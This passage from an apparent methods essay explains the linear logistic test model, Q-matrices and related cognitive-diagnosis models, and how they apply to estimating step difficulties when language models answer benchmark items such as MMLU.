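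In Fischer's calculus analysis, one of the LLTM's founding examples, even whether to count repeated uses of an operation was hard to settle. At first some operations came out with negative difficulties, which would mean that having to use a rule made an item easier. Many items needed these operations more than once. Fischer suggested that the number of times a rule comes up doesn't matter to someone who has mastered it. When he recoded the Q-matrix to record only whether an item needed each operation, all the difficulties became positive. Klaus Kubinger later found that an LLTM with the full counts could fit with positive difficulties after all.

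In other cases the steps alone did not adequately explain item difficulty. Kubinger analysed a university statistics exam in terms of operations such as identifying a variable's measurement scale and checking whether data are normally distributed. The Rasch model fitted significantly better than the LLTM until he added each item's position in the booklet and the length of its text. Sonnleitner found something similar with a German reading test in 2008. Eight text features, including coherence and the need to infer causes, did not reproduce the item difficulties until he added the number of answer options and the number of correct ones.

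These additions make the model fit acceptably but weaken the claim about procedure, because they concern how the test was presented. They were also added after the original hypothesis had failed, so they need confirmation on a new sample. Evaluators of language models can include separate columns for answer format and prompt length in the Q-matrix from the start. They can avoid position effects by starting a new conversation for each item.

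### Why the strict test usually rejects the model

The LLTM assumes that the steps explain difficulty perfectly, which De Boeck calls "rather unrealistic". With enough respondents, the likelihood-ratio test will detect even a small departure from this assumption. For an item that half the respondents solve, the standard error of its difficulty is roughly $2/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of respondents. With 100 respondents the standard error is 0.2, so an error of 0.1 in the predicted difficulty can't be distinguished from noise. With 10,000 respondents it is 0.02, and the same error is five standard errors. In the fraction test study, the likelihood-ratio test rejected the LLTM despite the correlation of .95, and the researchers attributed this to their large sample.

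Rejection is especially common when researchers apply the LLTM to an existing test that was not built from a process model. Fischer came to think that many applications had produced little that was relevant to psychology or test construction, because the items did not fit the Rasch model or the researchers lacked a concrete enough hypothesis about how people solve the task. But he and Anton Formann warned against overrating the significance test, and argued that merely writing down the hypotheses the LLTM requires "leads to a clearer understanding of the substantive problems".

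### Adding an error term

A more forgiving version of the LLTM gives each item its own error, $\varepsilon_i$, for whatever the steps fail to explain:

$$\text{difficulty}_i = c + \sum_j q_{ij}\,\eta_j + \varepsilon_i$$

The errors have a mean of zero and a variance that must be estimated. Luo and Yang (2024), in *Efficiency of computerized adaptive testing with a cognitively designed item bank*, give the share of the variance in item difficulty that the steps explain as the total variance minus the error variance, divided by the total variance.

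De Boeck tried this on a questionnaire about verbal aggression, in which 316 Belgian students said whether they would curse, scold or shout in frustrating situations. It is not a reasoning test, but its 24 items came from a fully crossed design. Here, an item is "difficult" if few people endorse it. The design features explained 87.5% of the variance in difficulty (total variance 1.28, error variance 0.16), and the predicted and freely estimated difficulties correlated at .94. The model with an error term still fitted clearly better than the strict LLTM.

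The weights barely changed, but their standard errors were two to three times larger. For example, the difference between doing something aggressive and wanting to do it went from 0.68 with a standard error of 0.06 to 0.71 with a standard error of 0.15. That effect is still clearly different from zero, but an effect of 0.2 would appear significant in the strict model, at more than three standard errors, and be indistinguishable from zero in the other.

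The larger standard errors are the right ones for claims about steps, because a claim such as "overlays make matrices harder" is about matrices in general, and the test contains only a sample of them. With De Boeck's error variance, a comparison between ten items with a feature and ten without has a standard error of about 0.18, even with unlimited respondents. With fifty items of each kind, it falls to 0.08. An evaluator who wants precise weights therefore needs many items, which is a good reason to build a generator.

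The fraction study may show what happens without an error term. All six operations contributed significantly in the LLTM, but two were no longer significant when the researchers ran an ordinary regression of the item difficulties on the operations. They attributed this to the small number of items. But the LLTM used the same items, and its smaller standard errors did not account for the unexplained variation between them. I would trust the regression more on those two operations.

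Software for both versions is free. The R package eRm fits the strict LLTM but reports easiness instead of difficulty, so the signs are reversed. The packages lme4 and eirm fit the version with an error term. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, used these two packages to analyze 166 runs of AI coding agents, each of which attempted the 500 programming tasks in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The only task feature was the software project each task came from, which explained 7% of the variance in difficulty. This low figure is unsurprising because a project's name doesn't describe the steps in a solution.

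### What a wrong Q-matrix does

All of this depends on the Q-matrix being right. Return to the invented matrix items, with a constant of −1, 0.8 per rule and 0.5 for an overlay, and suppose the test-maker overlooks one of the three rules in item D:

| Item | Overlay | Actual rules | Actual difficulty | Rules in the Q-matrix | Fitted difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 1 | −0.2 | 1 | −0.36 |
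| B | Yes | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.62 |
| C | No | 3 | 1.4 | 3 | 1.56 |
| D | Yes | 3 | 1.9 | **2** | 1.58 |

A least-squares fit to the actual difficulties now gives 0.96 per rule and 0.98 for an overlay. The one wrong entry has nearly doubled the apparent effect of overlays, because item D is harder than its two recorded rules can explain and the fit attributes the extra difficulty to the overlay. The fitted and actual difficulties still correlate at .95, so a high correlation does not establish that each weight measures the effect it is named for.

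With only four items, one error has a large effect. In a longer test, the effect depends on how many of the steps each item needs. In a 1993 simulation summarised by Baghaei and Kubinger, Frank Baker found that wrong entries in the Q-matrix did more harm when each item needed few steps. When items need many steps, a few errors tend to average out. The number of respondents made little difference, as we would expect, since more answers can't correct a mistake in the description of the items.

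Test-makers often try several Q-matrices and keep the one that fits best. This is legitimate as exploration, but the chosen Q-matrix may fit only the sample used to select it, and two quite different Q-matrices can fit equally well.

### Language models as respondents

A human test might have a thousand respondents and thirty items, whereas benchmarks usually have many items and few respondents. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), for example, estimated two numbers for every item from 24 language models. It stabilised the estimates with prior distributions, which pull extreme values towards the middle. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) ran 18,000 simulation conditions based on six benchmarks and found that methods fast enough for large benchmarks can give unreliable item estimates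 and rankings when there are few language models or their abilities are not normally distributed.

Having few respondents affects the LLTM less than most statistical models, because it estimates a few weights from all the items together. But it makes the check against freely estimated difficulties less precise. With 24 respondents, the standard error of an item's difficulty is at least 0.4. If the true difficulties have a standard deviation of 1, even a perfect process model's predictions would be expected to correlate only about .93 with the estimated difficulties, and less if many items are very easy or very hard.

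Language models are also related to each other. If an evaluator includes ten fine-tuned versions of one model that answer almost identically, the software counts them as ten respondents and may report standard errors up to three times too small. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) links how differently language models generate text to how much their failures overlap. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) used more than 6,500 leaderboard entries. When they plotted ability against average score for one subject, the entries formed separate curved bands, one made up mostly of descendants of Mistral.

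One remedy is to remove similar models from the sample. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, chose 114 language models whose patterns of right and wrong answers all correlated below .8 with each other. This removes near-copies, but the most similar remaining pair still correlated at .78 and is hardly independent.

A further difficulty is that the linear logistic test model requires the Rasch model to fit. On Bulut's coding data, a model that lets tasks differ in how sharply they separate strong agents from weak ones fitted clearly better. Bulut kept the Rasch model because the two ranked the agents almost identically, but the misfit is more worrying when estimating step difficulties. Of 270 high school mathematics questions that Takayama and Shimizu analysed, 121 did not separate stronger from weaker language models at all, so it makes little sense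 to ask which steps make those questions hard.

### Sampling one language model many times

An evaluator can also ask one language model the same question hundreds of times, in separate conversations, and record how often it is right, whereas a person would remember the question. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 computer-terminal tasks, Bulut entered the number of successes out of about five attempts per task.

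Takayama and Shimizu point out that repeated queries reduce noise but do not create new respondents. One respondent may be enough for a claim about one language model. In that case, the ability parameter becomes part of the constant, and the LLTM becomes a logistic regression of success on the step counts. The regression needs an error term for items, because sampling 20 items 500 times each gives 10,000 answers but only 20 items' worth of evidence about the steps.

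Difficulties estimated from repeated attempts by one language model differ in meaning from those estimated from a group of models. A 70% success rate across ten models may mean that seven always solve the item and three never do, whereas the same rate for one model means that its output varies between attempts. The single-model difficulty bears more directly on how that model works, but it depends on the temperature setting, which controls how random the output is. At a temperature of zero, most answers repeat, so extra samples add little.

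### When nearly every answer is right

Strong language models often solve every item of a kind that people find challenging. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that many of its 5,255 starting benchmark items contributed little information because nearly every model passed or failed them. Land and Bikel dropped 1,685 items, 8% of their total, because all their generative models gave the same answer, usually the correct one. *Lost in Benchmarks?* reports that mainstream benchmarks separate the top models poorly.

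Easy items require many answers, even when respondents get a few wrong. In the earlier example of an extra rule that lowers the logit by 0.7, about 140 answers to each kind of item would usually be enough to detect the drop for a respondent with ability 1. For a respondent with ability 4, whose success rate barely changes, the evaluator needs about 1,300 answers to each kind. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) similarly reports that when language models replace human test-takers and their abilities vary too little, difficulty estimates become unreliable, especially for easy items, and the whole difficulty scale shrinks.

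Dropping the items that everyone solves is not a good solution when testing a process model. These tend to be the items with the fewest steps, which the model correctly predicted to be easy. Without them, the remaining difficulties cover a narrower range, and their correlation with the model's predictions falls.

In the invented example, a language model with ability 4 would solve a three-rule item without an overlay 93% of the time and a six-rule item 55% of the time. Success does tend to fall as problems grow. In *VeryTrace* (2026), which tested ways of checking language models' reasoning on a planning task, every method did worse as the simulated world got larger. But long items also add other demands, such as keeping one's place and copying intermediate results correctly. If the Q-matrix has no column for these demands, their difficulty is counted in the weight for rules. The evaluator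 also assumes that the sixth rule adds as much difficulty as the second, and may have no human data for comparison, since few people would solve such items.

**Answers without a reasoning trace.** Some language models can answer without a reasoning trace, which usually makes multi-step items harder, so errors reappear. This changes what the evaluator is studying, and the difference may be large. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) trained small classifiers to predict a language model's eventual answer from its internal state at different points in its reasoning trace. On tasks that require combining several steps, early states were of little use for predicting the answer. If the language model works out much of the answer in the trace on such tasks, step difficulties measured without the trace may be a poor guide to how it performs in normal use. Some reasoning models also do not let the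 evaluator switch the trace off.

**Answer probabilities.** On a multiple-choice item, a language model may assign the correct option a probability of 0.99 or 0.90. Both count as correct, but the logits are 4.6 and 2.2, so an evaluator can see an item becoming harder long before errors appear. Takayama and Shimizu ran simulations that started with 100 respondents who gave right-or-wrong answers. Adding 50 respondents with answer probabilities improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong answers. The size of the gain depends on how noisy the probabilities are, and the researchers assumed the noise level rather than measuring it.

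Many commercial interfaces don't reveal these probabilities, and a language model that writes a trace first has no single probability for its answer before it starts. The items also need fixed options, which lets a respondent compare options instead of working out the answer. Probabilities and right-or-wrong scores are not interchangeable. For 22 language models that appeared on two leaderboards, Takayama and Shimizu found that the average probability of the correct option was systematically lower than the share of correct answers. Most of the gap closed when they counted the most probable option as the answer. An evaluator who mixes the two kinds of score could therefore mistake a change in scoring for a difference in ability between models, or for a difference in difficulty between items if some items have only one kind of score. Even if every score is a probability, the weights describe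 which steps make a language model less confident in the correct option, and the evaluator still has to check that the same steps make it fail.

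## Choosing how steps combine and allowing for different strategies

The LLTM adds step difficulties on the logit scale. This assumes something about how the steps combine, and the assumption can be wrong even when the list of steps is right. Adding makes sense if the steps draw on something shared, such as working memory, so that each step makes the whole item a bit harder and a strong respondent can compensate. It makes less sense if the respondent works through the steps in sequence and a single failure makes the answer wrong.

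### Adding difficulties or multiplying successes

Suppose a language model gets each step right 95% of the time, its errors are independent, and an item comes out right only if every step does. Accuracy on an item with $n$ steps is then $0.95^n$:

| Steps | Accuracy | Logit | Logit cost per added step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .95 | 2.94 | |
| 5 | .77 | 1.23 | 0.43 |
| 10 | .60 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 20 | .36 | −0.58 | 0.10 |

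Under the LLTM, the last column would be constant. An evaluator who tested only items with one and five steps would estimate a weight of 0.43 per step. The LLTM would then predict 29% accuracy at ten steps and less than 1% at twenty, but the chain gives 60% and 36%.

The simplest check is to plot the logit of accuracy against the number of steps. The LLTM implies a straight line, while the chain implies a curve that drops steeply and then flattens. If the plot uses the logarithm of accuracy instead, the chain gives the straight line and the LLTM gives a curve. While errors are rare, the logit of a chain's accuracy falls by roughly 0.7 each time the number of steps doubles. An LLTM can therefore approximate a chain quite well if the Q-matrix contains the logarithm of the step count.

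The plot needs to cover a wide range of step counts. A straight line through the chain's values at five and ten steps differs from its value at seven by only about one percentage point, and detecting that difference would take thousands of answers.

Real steps can also differ in difficulty and depend on one another, which changes the shape of the curve. If later steps are harder, perhaps because there is more to keep track of, the curve can straighten out. A chain whose success rate falls from 97% on the second step to 75% on the tenth produces exactly the LLTM's line. Dependent errors flatten the curve. A language model that misreads 5% of items at the start and then makes no mistakes has an accuracy of 95% at every length. Differences between items also flatten the curve. If half the items have a success rate of 99% per step and the other half 91%, accuracy at twenty steps is 48%, compared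 with 36% if every item had a rate of 95%. Guessing flattens the curve too, since accuracy on a four-option item rarely falls much below 25%. The plot can rule out a chain of equal, independent steps, but a curve of the right shape is weak evidence for one.

### Measuring the steps separately

An evaluator can get better evidence by testing the steps one at a time. Embretson's multicomponent latent trait model is built for such data. It gives each component of the task its own Rasch model and multiplies the success probabilities:

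$$P(\text{correct}) = \prod_k \frac{e^{\theta_k - b_{ik}}}{1+e^{\theta_k - b_{ik}}}$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the respondent's ability on component $k$, and $b_{ik}$ is the difficulty of that component in item $i$. Take an item with two components, each of difficulty 0. A respondent with an ability of 1 on both has a success probability of 0.73 × 0.73 = 0.53. A respondent with abilities of 3 and −1 has the same average ability, but a success probability of only 0.95 × 0.27 = 0.26. The more common multidimensional models add the abilities, so they could give both respondents the same probability of success. Embretson and Yang (2006), in *Multicomponent Latent Trait Models for Complex Tasks*, argue that adding is wrong for tasks done in stages, because skill at a late stage can't repair a failure at an early one.

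Embretson's original application used verbal analogies. People first answered ordinary analogy items. Later they saw the same analogies without the answer options and had to state the rule. Finally they received a correct rule and had to pick the option that fitted it. Each item therefore yielded separate results for the whole item, finding the rule, and applying it. Two further parameters link the components to the whole item: the probability of solving it after succeeding on both components, and the probability of solving it after failing at least one.

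Embretson and Yang also describe a similar analysis of synonym items, in which the components were thinking of a possible synonym and judging whether it fits. The model fitted well, and thinking of a synonym mattered far more to success than judging it.

A more general version of the Q-matrix uses item features to predict the difficulty of each component. For questions about a short paragraph, vocabulary and syntax affect how hard the text is to understand, while the inference required affects how hard it is to decide on an answer. A single list of features for the whole item would not show which features affect which component.

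Most tests record only whether the whole item was right. Embretson and Yang report a new method that estimates components from such data. In a simulation with 2,000 respondents, the estimated component abilities correlated at about .82 with the true ones, compared with .93 when subtask answers were also available. The simulated data came from the two-component model, so the study shows that the method can recover components that exist but doesn't test whether it can detect their absence.

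Subtasks are easy to test separately with language models, because an evaluator can put each one in a fresh conversation. Suppose a model finds the rule on 80% of items and applies a given rule correctly on 70%. If the two kinds of failure are independent, it should solve 56% of the whole items. If they overlap as much as possible, it could solve 70%. An accuracy of 75% would exceed both figures, which would suggest either that the model solves some items without going through both steps or that the subtasks were harder than the steps they stand for. The second could happen if, for instance, the answer options in the whole items help a respondent find the rule.

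### Requiring every skill

The multicomponent model treats each ability as a matter of degree. The DINA model (short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate") treats skills as things a respondent either has or lacks. Only two probabilities matter for each item:

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-s_i)^{\xi}\,g_i^{\,1-\xi}$$

The variable $\xi$ is 1 if the respondent has every skill that the Q-matrix lists for item $i$ and 0 otherwise. A respondent with all the skills fails only by slipping, with probability $s_i$. Anyone else succeeds only by guessing, with probability $g_i$, whether they lack one skill or all of them. If $s_i$ is 0.1 and $g_i$ is 0.2, respondents with all the skills succeed 90% of the time and everyone else succeeds 20% of the time.

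*Cognitive Assessment Models With Few Assumptions* (Junker and Sijtsma, 2001) illustrates this with nine tasks given to 417 schoolchildren. A child might learn that stick A is shorter than B and B is shorter than C, and then have to compare A with C. Other tasks used the sizes of disks or the weights of balls, and some had four or five objects. In the Q-matrix, a task with four balls needs three skills: reasoning about weight, holding two premises in mind, and holding a third as well.

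The Rasch model fitted these data well after the researchers excluded tasks that no child in the analysis solved. But an LLTM with a single weight for a third premise could not describe the task difficulties, because going from three objects to four added 2.3 logits for sticks and 7.4 for balls. Part of each increase comes from the scoring, since the four-object tasks had two questions and children had to answer both correctly, but this applied to both sticks and balls.

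DINA needs only right-or-wrong answers, but it needs many of them because the items have to distinguish between skill profiles, and ten skills allow 1,024 profiles. Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, applied DINA to 2,765 language models, on the grounds that hard mathematics problems often require several skills at once.

DINA is a fairly crude description of procedure. It treats an item that needs a skill five times the same as one that needs it once, so it can't represent errors that build up over a long chain. A related model, NIDA, models slips separately for each skill. With a 5% slip rate for each skill, a respondent who has all the skills gets 95% of one-skill items right and 77% of five-skill items, as in the chain above. But NIDA doesn't count repeated uses of the same skill either.

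The names "slip" and "guess" are a bit misleading. Junker and Sijtsma warn that actual slipping and guessing may be the least important reasons for a surprising answer. The question may be badly worded, the Q-matrix may be wrong, or the respondent may have used another strategy.

*Model Evaluation and Multiple Strategies in Cognitive Diagnosis* (de la Torre and Douglas, 2008) extends DINA to allow for alternative strategies. Their example includes the fraction problem from earlier, 4 4/12 − 2 7/12. A student can convert both numbers to improper fractions instead of borrowing: 52/12 − 31/12 = 21/12, or 1 3/4. When they simulated students who could use either of two strategies and then fitted a DINA model with only one, many of the estimated guessing probabilities were too high. If a language model's estimated guessing probability on open-ended fraction problems is 40%, the Q-matrix is probably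 missing a strategy.

### Respondents who use different strategies

A mixture model allows for different strategies by giving each one its own Q-matrix and step weights. *Modeling Item Responses When Different Subjects Employ Different Solution Strategies* (Mislevy and Verhelst, 1987) sets out the approach with an invented three-item test. Each item asks whether two drawings show the same object at different angles. Some people rotate the object in their heads, while others compare its features one by one. Each 60 degrees of rotation adds 1 to an item's difficulty for the first group, and each feature adds 1.5 for the second.

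| Item | Rotation | Features to match | Difficulty when rotating | Difficulty when comparing features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60° | 3 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 120° | 2 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 180° | 1 | 1.0 | −1.0 |

Suppose a respondent with ability 0 gets item 1 wrong and the other two right. For someone who rotates, the probability of this pattern is 0.27 × 0.50 × 0.27, or about 0.04. For someone who compares features, it is 0.88 × 0.38 × 0.73, or about 0.24. If three quarters of people rotate, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of 69% that this respondent compares features, up from 25% before the answers. Mislevy and Verhelst average over a normal distribution of abilities instead of assuming a known ability, and get 72%. At ability 0, a second set of three items with the same results would raise the 69% to about 94%.

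In practice the step weights and the share of people using each strategy are unknown too. The software estimates both from everyone's answers, counting each respondent towards each strategy in proportion to the probability that they used it.

The answers in this example can distinguish the two strategies because the items that are hard under one are easy under the other. If the same items were hard under both, the answers would be very weak evidence of which strategy a respondent used. Perfect scores are again uninformative. The method also assumes that the list of strategies is complete, so it assigns someone who uses a third strategy to one of the two groups, possibly with high confidence.

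A single-strategy model can fit the data well even when people use different strategies. Mislevy and Verhelst generated answers to four items from 1,000 simulated respondents who followed a Rasch model and 200 who guessed at random. An ordinary Rasch model fitted the combined data acceptably, but its estimates of item difficulty ranged only from −0.32 to 0.25, while the true values ranged from −0.51 to 0.41. A two-group model's estimates were close to the true values. Mislevy and Verhelst suggest using about fifty items, or recording more than whether each answer was right, such as response times or which wrong option people chose.

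Total scores can also hide strategies in real tests. They describe K. S. Macrae's study of the Raven test, in which groups of different ages and educational backgrounds did not differ significantly in total scores. But people with academic backgrounds were much more likely to report using an "algorithmic" method than a "holistic" one. In the schoolchildren's tasks, the differences between the disks were large enough to see, so some children apparently just looked at the disks instead of reasoning from the premises. The researchers knew this only because they had asked for explanations.

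### When one language model changes strategy

People often use more than one strategy, but so far we have assumed that each respondent uses the same one throughout. *Modeling Student Strategy Usage with Mixed Membership Models* (Galyardt, 2012) reports that 99% of children use more than one strategy for addition. For 7 + 2, for example, a child might remember the answer or count up from 7. Mixed membership models therefore describe each person by a blend of strategies instead of putting them in one group.

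Respondents may switch strategies between items, so Mislevy and Verhelst suggest adding a third group for people who use whichever strategy suits each item. For this group, the three items above would have difficulties of −1, 0 and −1, so the middle item would be the hardest. The two-strategy version of DINA similarly counts an item as solvable if the respondent has all the skills for at least one strategy. De la Torre and Douglas note that this lets people switch strategies between items, but it also assumes that they will find a strategy that works, and it can't estimate which one they used.

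A language model may do the same, for instance by recalling the answers to small multiplications and calculating the larger ones. The evaluator then has to specify which items the model recalls and which it calculates, because labeling the whole model a "calculator" or a "recaller" would be wrong. The evaluator also has to justify this division on grounds other than the error rates it is supposed to explain.

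The method has more trouble when a language model switches strategies between samples. Suppose a language model with ability 0 answers each of the three items many times in separate conversations, rotating in 60% of its attempts and comparing features in the rest. Its success rates on the three items are then 49%, 45% and 45%. The angle of rotation and the number of features both appear to have almost no effect, although every answer came from a procedure in which one of them matters a great deal. An evaluator could easily conclude that neither process model has anything to do with how the language model works.

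A mixture model can't fix this analysis, because it needs several answers produced by the same strategy to identify that strategy, and separate conversations give only one answer per attempt. The evaluator could put several items in one conversation, but then the language model might keep using a strategy because it had used it on the previous item. It's probably better to record something else about each attempt, such as the wrong option chosen or the length of the reasoning trace. Even if that works, the result is a rate under a particular prompt and temperature, such as "rotates in about 60% of attempts", not a fixed property of the language model.

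### Whether one difficulty order serves every language model

Pooling language models to estimate step difficulties assumes that roughly the same items are hard for all of them. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, provide the most direct evidence on this. They analysed the answers of 1,348 language models to 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. They added one term to the Rasch model:

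$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \text{ability} - \text{difficulty} - \text{distance}$$

The software places every language model and every item on a two-dimensional map, so an item can be easy for language models near it and hard for those far away.

For some language models, the order of item difficulty was exactly reversed. On Web of Lies, a task about who is telling the truth, BgGPT correctly answered all 122 items whose answer was "yes" and none of the 128 whose answer was "no", while Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. No single count of reasoning steps could predict the difficulty of these items for both models.

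This pattern probably has little to do with reasoning. A language model that always said "yes" or always said "no" would produce it, even though the data record only whether each answer was correct. Luo and colleagues found the same thing more widely when they measured how often neighbouring items on the map shared a correct answer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 means always. Yes/no items scored 0.96 and items with lettered options scored 0.37. The yes/no figure fell to 0.37 when the researchers let each language model's accuracy depend on the correct answer, and to 0.11 when they let that dependence vary by task.

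How an answer is scored also matters. In a separate test using the same prompt, items clustered more by correct answer when scoring used the probability of an option's letter instead of its text. The increase was modest, at 0.06 for 17 language models and 0.09 for all 18.

Some differences between language models remained after the researchers allowed for tasks and correct answers. They hid a tenth of the answers from 100 of the models and tried to predict them. Adding the map improved the predictions in all ten overlapping trials. The geometric mean of the probability assigned to what actually happened rose from about 70% to 72%. The gain is small but consistent, so a single difficulty order leaves out something real even after answer preferences are removed. Different procedures could explain this, but so could different training data.

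Raw disagreement between two language models is much weaker evidence. A fine-tuned version of Phi-3-mini and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B had almost the same total score, yet on 37% of the items only one of them was right. But even two identical respondents would disagree on half the items if each had an even chance of answering every item correctly.

Subtracting the answer preferences can change a model's rank substantially, but the corrected ranking isn't obviously closer to the truth. When Luo and colleagues removed the estimated contribution of the correct answer, the Phi model moved from 396th place to 814th and the DeepSeek model from 344th to 97th. In the smaller test, the same kind of correction made the ranking agree less with the one from scoring the option text, and the correlation fell from .98 to .88 for 17 language models.

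The language models came from a public leaderboard, and many are small or well behind today's best, so current ones may have weaker answer preferences. An evaluator who generates items can largely avoid the problem by asking for open answers, or by using each correct answer equally often at every number of steps. Otherwise, if the six-step items have more "no" answers than the two-step items, a language model that tends to say "yes" will appear to struggle with long chains. Estimating the step weights separately for each language model before pooling them also helps, because a pooled weight can be an average that describes none of them.

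## Adding step features to benchmarks that already exist

Building a test from a process model takes several studies for each new type of item. Public leaderboards already contain thousands of language models' answers to thousands of benchmark items. Some researchers start from these items, score each one on features that might make it hard, and check whether the features predict its difficulty. This takes much less work than building a test, but nobody chose the items with those features in mind.

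### Nine text features on MMLU

MMLU is a widely used benchmark of 14,042 four-option questions in 57 subjects, such as college biology and formal logic. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) estimated each question's difficulty from the answers of 1,000 open-weight language models. A program scored each question's text, without the answer options, on nine features.

The features closest to solution steps are reasoning depth and the number of reasoning operations. The program looks for words that a hand-made lexicon associates with operations and gives each one a weight, such as 1 for a conjunction and 4 for a causal conditional. It links these words in a graph, and reasoning depth is the total weight along the heaviest chain.

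Paquin and Jain describe their analysis as an LLTM with an error term. They fitted it separately to 3,153 items from STEM subjects and 10,889 items from all other subjects, using a division made by MMLU's designers. Each weight below is the change in difficulty, in standard deviations, when a feature rises by one standard deviation.

| Feature | What the program measures | Weight in STEM | Weight elsewhere | *p* for the difference |
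|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning depth | Heaviest chain of linked operation words | 0.073 | 0.115 | 1.00 |
| Reasoning operations | Number of operation words | 0.088 | −0.010 | .46 |
| Dependency distance | Average gap between grammatically linked words | 0.102 | 0.004 | .12 |
| Syntactic depth | Levels of nesting in the grammar | −0.037 | 0.012 | .84 |
| Entity density | Share of words that belong to named entities | 0.140 | 0.001 | .014 |
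| Word rarity | How uncommon the content words are | 0.047 | −0.010 | .46 |
| Concreteness | How concrete the content words are | −0.021 | 0.078 | .46 |
| Semantic depth | Levels of nesting in the meaning | 0.035 | 0.055 | 1.00 |
| Negation | Amount of text under a negation, adjusted for length | −0.033 | −0.038 | 1.00 |

Across all 14,042 items, the nine features together explained 3.57% of the variance in difficulty. By comparison, the five operators for number series explained 69%. Paquin and Jain point out that text features typically explain 10 to 30% in educational tests, and only when the items are all of one kind, whereas MMLU combines 57 kinds.

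They also compared the features with other predictors, this time on items held out from the fitting. The nine features explained 3.3% of the variance. Eight features of the answer options, such as how closely the wrong options resemble the right one, explained 6.8%. A text encoder (a neural network that turns text into numbers) applied to the question and options explained 12.7%, and the subject name alone explained 13.5%.

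The encoder's figure doesn't support Paquin and Jain's conclusion that no method could recover most of the difficulty from the text. They treat the figure as a ceiling, but the encoder was small and they didn't train it for this task. Adding the subject's name raised the figure to 16%, although a reader can usually tell the subject from the question, so the encoder evidently didn't capture some of the information in the text.

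### Which differences survived

The features explained about twice as much variance in STEM (7.3%) as elsewhere (3.6%), but the gap was not significant (p = .08), because arbitrary groups of 19 subjects often produce gaps that large. Five of the nine weights differed significantly between the groups when every item was treated as independent. But items within a subject share sources, authors and format, so Paquin and Jain estimate that the effective sample size is closer to 57 than to 14,042. When they used a bootstrap that treats each subject as a unit and corrected for testing nine features, only the difference in entity density remained significant. A joint test of all nine differences gave p = .060.

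They attribute the surviving difference to names acting as constraints to reason about in STEM questions and as cues for recall in other subjects. A simpler possibility is that in STEM the feature partly counts the numbers in a question, because spaCy, the tagger they used, normally labels numbers, dates and quantities as entities too.

The table gives little support to the paper's central claim that MMLU mainly measures factual retrieval and not reasoning. Entity density and word rarity were supposed to capture retrieval, but neither had any real effect in non-STEM subjects, where retrieval should matter most. Reasoning depth had almost the same effect per unit in STEM and non-STEM subjects.

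Reasoning depth is also a poor measure of the number of steps. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with annotated solutions, reasoning depth correlated at only .155 with the number of calculator steps after controlling for question length. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, it showed no relationship to human difficulty ratings after the same adjustment. A weak result for this feature is therefore little evidence about whether reasoning steps make MMLU items harder.

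A step feature can easily mislead. In one analysis of STEM items, the accuracy of stronger language models seemed to fall more steeply with reasoning depth, with a correlation of −.77 between ability and slope. But when Paquin and Jain simulated answers with no such effect, they got a correlation of −.90. Weak language models already score near the guessing rate of 25%, so their accuracy has little room to fall. When Paquin and Jain included guessing in the statistical model, a small effect remained, at 0.086 logits per standard deviation of depth and unit of ability.

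The researchers concede that text structure is not a dominant cause of difficulty, that several findings are marginal, and that their program is weakest on mathematical notation. They also could not fit the full LLTM with an error term in one step. Their attempt gave an unexplained spread between items of 4.93 logits, although the difficulties themselves had a standard deviation of only 2.24, and longer runs reversed the sign of two of the nine differences. The published results instead come from ordinary regressions on difficulties estimated beforehand.

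### Demand ratings by a language model

A language model can judge demands that a word-counting program can't. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rate 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks on 18 demand scales. They call the rated collection ADeLe, for annotated demand levels. Eleven scales cover general capabilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover extraneous sources of difficulty, namely how unusual an item is and how much work it bundles together. Each item also has a nineteenth number for how hard its answer is to guess.

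Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above" and has a rubric with three example items per level. GPT-4o rated one item on one scale at a time. For instance, a puzzle might link five groups in a chain of "all", "some" and "no" statements, and the solver has to work out how the first group relates to the last. That puzzle might get a 4 for logical reasoning and a 0 for understanding other minds.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 50 items per scale, with three raters per item, and settled larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with the final human ratings averaged .86 on an index where values above .70 usually count as good. But the index is lenient. By its usual formula, two ratings one level apart on a six-level scale score about .83, so GPT-4o may often have been a level off.

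Zhou and colleagues then trained a separate predictor for each of 15 language models. Each predictor was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and its only inputs were the 19 numbers for each item. They evaluated each predictor by its AUC, the probability that an item the language model solved gets a higher predicted chance of success than an item it failed. Random guessing gives an AUC of .50.

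| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model reading the text |
|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | .84 | About the same |
| Items from new tasks | .81 | .79 |
| Items from new benchmarks | .75 | Lower |

The AUC is easy to misread as accuracy. Microsoft's *ADeLe* article reports "approximately 88% accuracy" for models like GPT-4o, but this figure seems to be GPT-4o's AUC of .882, not the percentage of predictions that were right.

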